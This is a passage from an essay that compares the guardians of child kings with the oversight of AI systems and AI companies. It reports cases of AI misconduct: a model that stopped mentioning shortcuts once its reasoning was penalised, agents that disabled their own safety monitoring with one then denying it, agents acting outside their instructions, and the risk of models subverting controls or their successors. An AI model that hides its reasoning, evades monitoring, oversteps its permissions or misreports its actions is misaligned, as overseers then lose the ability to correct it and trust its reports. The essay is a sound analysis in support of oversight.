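If the 26 per cent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80, so a careful reader could still have found most of the shortcuts. But an overseer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown.

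In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from one pair of runs that Google analysed afterwards. Paget had warned Somerset that snapping at his councillors would similarly stop them from speaking up.

Even without a penalty, the written reasoning may leave out what matters. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Overseers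 may be able to read less of a model's thinking as it does more of it this way.

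## Which checks on guardians carry over to the oversight of AI

A child king could not judge most of what his guardians told him, so the people who tried to protect him relied largely on arrangements that would work even if he never noticed a lie. People who oversee AI need similar arrangements for questions where critics and written reasoning do not help them. Each check on guardians has a rough counterpart in AI companies or in law, but the counterpart will work only if the reason the old check worked still applies.

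Both an AI system and the company that built it can be in the guardian's position. The system acts for the company, and the company decides how much risk to take on behalf of a public that sees little of its work. A check that restrains one may do nothing to restrain the other.

### Custody of weights and computers

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and needs computers to run on. Whoever controls both can stop the model, alter it or isolate it. With AI, the weaker party has custody of the stronger one, so overseers start from a much better position than James V, whom Angus kept under guard.

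AI developers do not always keep control of their systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's layers of defence. During research, OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems. It monitors models closely when its own staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them. But earlier that year, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, the journalist Dmytro Syzov wrote that a new case of agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August (*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, 2026, original in Ukrainian).

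Custody of a king was valuable because there was only one of him. When James reached Stirling in 1528, Angus lost the only king he could govern through. A model can exist in many copies, so custody of it lasts only while every copy is secured. If one gets out, securing the others does not recover it, and a company that publishes a model's weights gives up custody permanently.

A copy of a model can also escape control while still inside the company that developed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might start a rogue deployment of itself there or corrupt its successor. Apollo, which tests AI systems for such covert behaviour, thinks some of the worst risks arise this way, often long before a model's release.

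Fortescue's rule was that nobody who would gain by a child's death should have charge of the child. It suggests that an AI model should not administer the computers that confine it, or train its own successor without supervision. Companies will find such a rule harder to follow as AI does more of their engineering and research.

### Who drafts what the overseer signs

Overseers of AI use two controls that resemble a royal seal. Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools a system can use, and human sign-off requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect.

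Sign-off is the weaker of the two, and *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of Chinese government to explain why. Emperors had the last word on everything but could not read every report, so power moved to the people who chose and drafted what the emperor saw. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first and which waited. An AI tool that searches an archive, ranks the results and writes a summary for an official is in a similar position. Niu's argument holds even if nobody lies, because a busy official will usually approve a polished draft when going back to the documents behind it would take much more work.

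Niu's other main case involves intimidation. Zhao Gao, chancellor to the Second Emperor of Qin, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some agreed with Zhao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted those who had told the truth, and the rest were too frightened to contradict him again. Niu compares this with training a model on human ratings, which can teach it to agree with people even when they are wrong. The parallel is loose, since Zhao frightened the officials on purpose and human raters reward flattery by accident. But in both cases the person at the top stops hearing bad news.

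Niu also found that from 2016 to 2024, states with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that efficient governments deal with failures internally, so the public never hears of them. Efficient governments may also have fewer failures, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

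The English ban of 1218 on permanent grants avoided the drafting problem, because a grant was invalid however good the argument for it. Withholding a permission from an AI agent works in much the same way, since nobody has to spot the flaw in the agent's draft. This check carries over well, as long as the agent cannot change its own permissions.

European law relies more on human judgment. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware that they may trust it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August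 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives a human overseer what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide. This authority is in one respect stronger than a child king's, because people could ignore his refusal, whereas software with a working stop control will stop. But the article cannot ensure that the overseer knows when to use that control. It also doesn't cover an AI company's use of its own models for research, where Apollo Research expects some of the most serious problems.

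### Agents that loosened their own supervision

In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases of its agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that one of the agents then denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign", the result of an agent persisting too hard with its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

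The duke of Somerset similarly enlarged his own commission in 1547, freeing himself from the duty to consult his colleagues. He wanted power, though, while the agents may only have been trying to finish a job. Somerset also needed the great seal, and other councillors could have objected, whereas the agents needed no one else's approval.

Whether the agents meant harm matters a great deal for predicting what they will do next, but much less for choosing a safeguard. Developers can tell agents, as the English lords told Gloucester, that they have only the powers expressly given to them. Under that rule, an instruction to speed up a task never implies permission to change the monitoring. An agent might still misread or ignore the rule, so it is safer to give it no means of changing the monitoring. The false denial is a reason to keep records that the agent cannot edit, because its own account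 of its actions is unreliable.

The public knows about these cases because OpenAI chose to publish them. In September the company had issued *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports from the previous six months. A guardian who reports his own abuses is unusual and deserves some credit, but a voluntary scheme is less likely to reveal the abuses he would rather hide.

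### Several approvers

The nearest thing to a minority council is a rule that several people must agree before something important happens. Article 14 has such a rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally check a match separately before anyone acts on it. Companies can require the same before releasing a model or giving it new powers.

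At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board comes closest to being a council. It hears disputes between the company and at least one of its outside assessors, and that assessor may take a complaint to it directly. The assessors are not a council, because none of them can vote on whether OpenAI trains or releases a model.

The lords who refused Gloucester stood to lose patronage by agreeing, while Northumberland chose his own councillors. The number of approvers therefore matters less than who appoints them and what they lose by saying yes. An executive who owns shares in an AI company usually gains from a release, so requiring five such executives to approve it is a weak check.

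Adding AI approvers is easy, but Carro and colleagues found with their panels of AI judges that copies of one model tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Bedford and Gloucester were unlikely to make the same mistake about Hainault because they had different lands, wives and ambitions.

### What nobody can take back

Scottish kings could cancel their guardians' grants because the land was still there. Much of what an AI agent does can also be reversed. Engineers can restore a deleted database from a backup, undo a change to a program, or go back to an earlier version of a model. But they cannot make stolen data secret again or recall weights from everyone who has downloaded them. A sensible rule would let agents act freely when the result is easy to reverse, and require approval beforehand when it cannot be reversed. The guardians of 1218 made a similar distinction between temporary and permanent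 grants.

Timing makes revocation a weaker check on AI. A Scottish king had until he was twenty-five to revoke grants made during his minority, but overseers of AI have no equivalent date, and later reviewers may know less than the systems they review. Revocation also depends on someone noticing the damage, and an AI agent can make thousands of changes in the time a person takes to check one.

Guardians had reason to make grants that would survive a revocation. Apollo Research plans to investigate whether OpenAI's models do something similar by trying to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). A model that could shape its successor would have a way around retraining, much as Cixi stayed in power by choosing the next child emperor.

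Companies can also hold back a model before customers have any access to revoke. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a question from the MP David Reed about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the American government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. A pause on release prevents the harm that customers might do or suffer, but it does not stop a company from using the model internally.

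### Evaluators inside the companies

Henry III's guardians could not dismiss the pope. Most of the outside bodies that examine AI companies in late 2026 are there by invitation.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and said Anthropic would start at once. In October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. According to Syzov, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks.

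OpenAI has moved in the same direction from a more restrictive starting point. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications before they came out. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo will check whether models could work covertly against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

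The terms for three of these arrangements show who can hold back what:

| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company may do | What the evaluator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access much like an employee's | Require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, but not veto a report | Publish, and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence | Publish two reports and explain how the limits affected them |
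| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Decide requests for more access, request redactions, and bar results about models it has not released | Control the text, report which requests OpenAI refused, and give the board's committee its full findings |

OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for assessors included time to fix problems before anyone published them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less reasonable for a finding that a model deceives its developers, which the public may need to know before the next model is released.

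Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable", but Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise warns, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

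Critics worried most about who the assessors can talk to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mortimer's spies in Edward III's household served a harsher purpose, but they also made it risky to bring a complaint to the person who most needed to hear it.

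### What the evaluators have found

METR's published work suggests that evaluators can contradict the companies they evaluate. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and judged Anthropic's argument inadequate. It found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

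On the same day, METR published a larger study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this study, whereas the October terms allowed redactions only in narrow categories. METR could still tell readers that evidence had been redacted and describe what kinds. It had far less missing evidence to report in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

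A committee of the House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December.

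Byrne was asking for something that English lords once kept to themselves. Under the articles of 1422, only the lords of the council could know how much money the king had. Some secrecy of that kind is defensible. But the council was part of the kingdom it governed, and a company that decides which evidence parliament may read is in a stronger position than any protector whose powers parliament defined.

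### Whether the enforcers could be dismissed

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

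The objection about social ties is the weakest of these, given what METR has published. An evaluator with no friends in the industry might also understand it less well. The objection about revocable access is much stronger. In 1715 a regent who needed the help of the Parlement of Paris restored its right to protest, and three years later he narrowed that right. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid any finding that would end that access, even if it has never avoided one.

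Governments have a more secure position in principle, though not always in practice. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In December 2026, the British government told Reed that its AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. Both statements can be true if each test requires the company's agreement.

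Paying evaluators is another difficulty. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation, but noted that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluators. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs. The pope's interest in Henry III was also partly financial, but his income depended on Henry keeping the throne, whereas an evaluator paid by a company profits from keeping that company satisfied, which doesn't necessarily keep the public safe.

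English taxpayers had the most lasting hold over Henry because he kept needing their consent. After a year of embarrassing incidents, companies want outside approval, so evaluators and governments can probably get better terms now than after the public loses interest. A law that made access a condition of each new large training run would turn that access from a one-time favour into something more like a tax that parliament has to renew. Without such a consequence, evaluation could have little effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about findings that carry little weight in a company's decisions.

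### Where AI systems are unlike regents

Guardians ruled in the child's name because people would not otherwise obey them. AI agents also borrow authority, since they work through accounts, passwords and computers that belong to someone else. But a sheriff who received an order from Angus could wonder whether the king had meant it, while a computer runs any command that carries the right credentials. This dependence on borrowed authority therefore protects humans less than it protected kings. It would protect them even less if AI systems came to control their own property and computers, because they could then act without borrowed authority, as Odoacer found he could govern Italy without an emperor.

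Guardians also feared punishment. Gloucester could lose his lands, and Somerset was beheaded. A company can switch off or retrain a model, but it is unclear whether a model fears this, and one that does might learn to hide its behaviour instead of obeying. Legal scholars have tried to apply agency law to AI. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI Loyalty*, proposed that AI systems should serve their users' interests, as lawyers and doctors must, and that their makers should disclose conflicts of interest. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for agents that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. A duty of loyalty can still be useful if it binds the company, which has money to lose. It would restrain the company as liability to account restrained a Roman tutor, but the company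 could restrain the model only as far as it knew how.

Fear of rivals works better as a check on AI companies than on models. Altman made his promise about evaluators after Anthropic had made one, so competition helped bring in outsiders. But competition is also Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence from Parliament. The rivalry between Beaufort and Gloucester also had mixed results. They watched each other closely, which benefited the lords, but their rivalry led to a fight in London.

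The most important difference is that child kings grew up. A king of nine understood more each year, and his guardian knew that in ten years the boy might be able to judge the guardian's actions. With AI, the adviser improves instead. In Aghion and Tirole's model, suppose an overseer understands half of all questions and her adviser understands 60 per cent. The adviser decides the questions that it understands and she does not, which are 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the total. If the questions then become harder, so that she understands only a fifth of them, and a better adviser understands 95 per cent, the adviser's share rises to 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent, even though her formal powers are the same.

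However, nobody could test a regent before appointing him. The English lords could not run a thousand trial minorities with copies of Gloucester, remove the witnesses from half of them and compare what he did, but developers can do roughly that with a model. They can also read its written reasoning, study its internal workings and change it by further training. Shared faults are an advantage here, because finding a fault in one copy reveals it in all of them.

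These methods have limits. Apollo names evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as one reason that examining a finished model is not enough. Gloucester, too, would have behaved well in a test he recognised. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. Still, developers can sometimes catch a model when it has not recognised a test, and they can examine it throughout training, as Apollo and METR now plan to do. On balance, this ability to inspect and retrain is the best reason to think that overseers of AI can do better than child kings, but its value depends on their using it before they give a model powers they cannot withdraw.

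### Can institutions keep up?

Hanson expected the laws and competition that restrain human agents to keep restraining more capable ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make a more recent case for institutions that does not depend on AI staying weak. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to grow quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital or court has to rewrite its procedures before it can hand much over to a machine, which gives it time to decide what to keep. They want governments to use this time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones, so the work most like governing may be slow to pass to AI.

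This argument is hardest to apply to AI companies, because they need no outsider's permission to use their own models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research, but was very uncertain about that share. Its judgment that models from 15 July had plausibly crossed a warning threshold appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. At the doubled rate, models would improve as much in that time as they previously did in about eight months. A month after the judgment appeared, the Commons committee was still asking for the evidence.

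Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They could fairly answer that their account predicts faster progress on well-specified tasks, and that such progress is little evidence of whether an AI could run a government or deceive one. But a company that automates its research could get far ahead of its overseers before any hospital or court had to adapt.

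A slow institution can still be effective if the people it supervises have to wait for it. When England's divided council was slow in 1430, the kingdom suffered because the war in France continued. Under the rule of 1218, a baron who wanted land permanently had to wait until the king grew up, and the delay did the crown no harm. At present, AI development continues while evaluators write their reports, so the public bears the burden of delay. Proposals to halt training on safety grounds would shift that burden to developers. So would a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, which White's letter says Amodei now wants. Developers would then have a reason to help evaluators work faster, including by showing them evidence that developers now redact.

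The main argument against such a rule is that a company or country that waits may be overtaken by one that does not. Henry III's barons all lived under the same guardians, so none could get a permanent grant by applying elsewhere. AI developers work in several countries, so the British government's answer to Reed mentions the G7, the G20 and new international technical standards, none of which yet requires a developer to stop.
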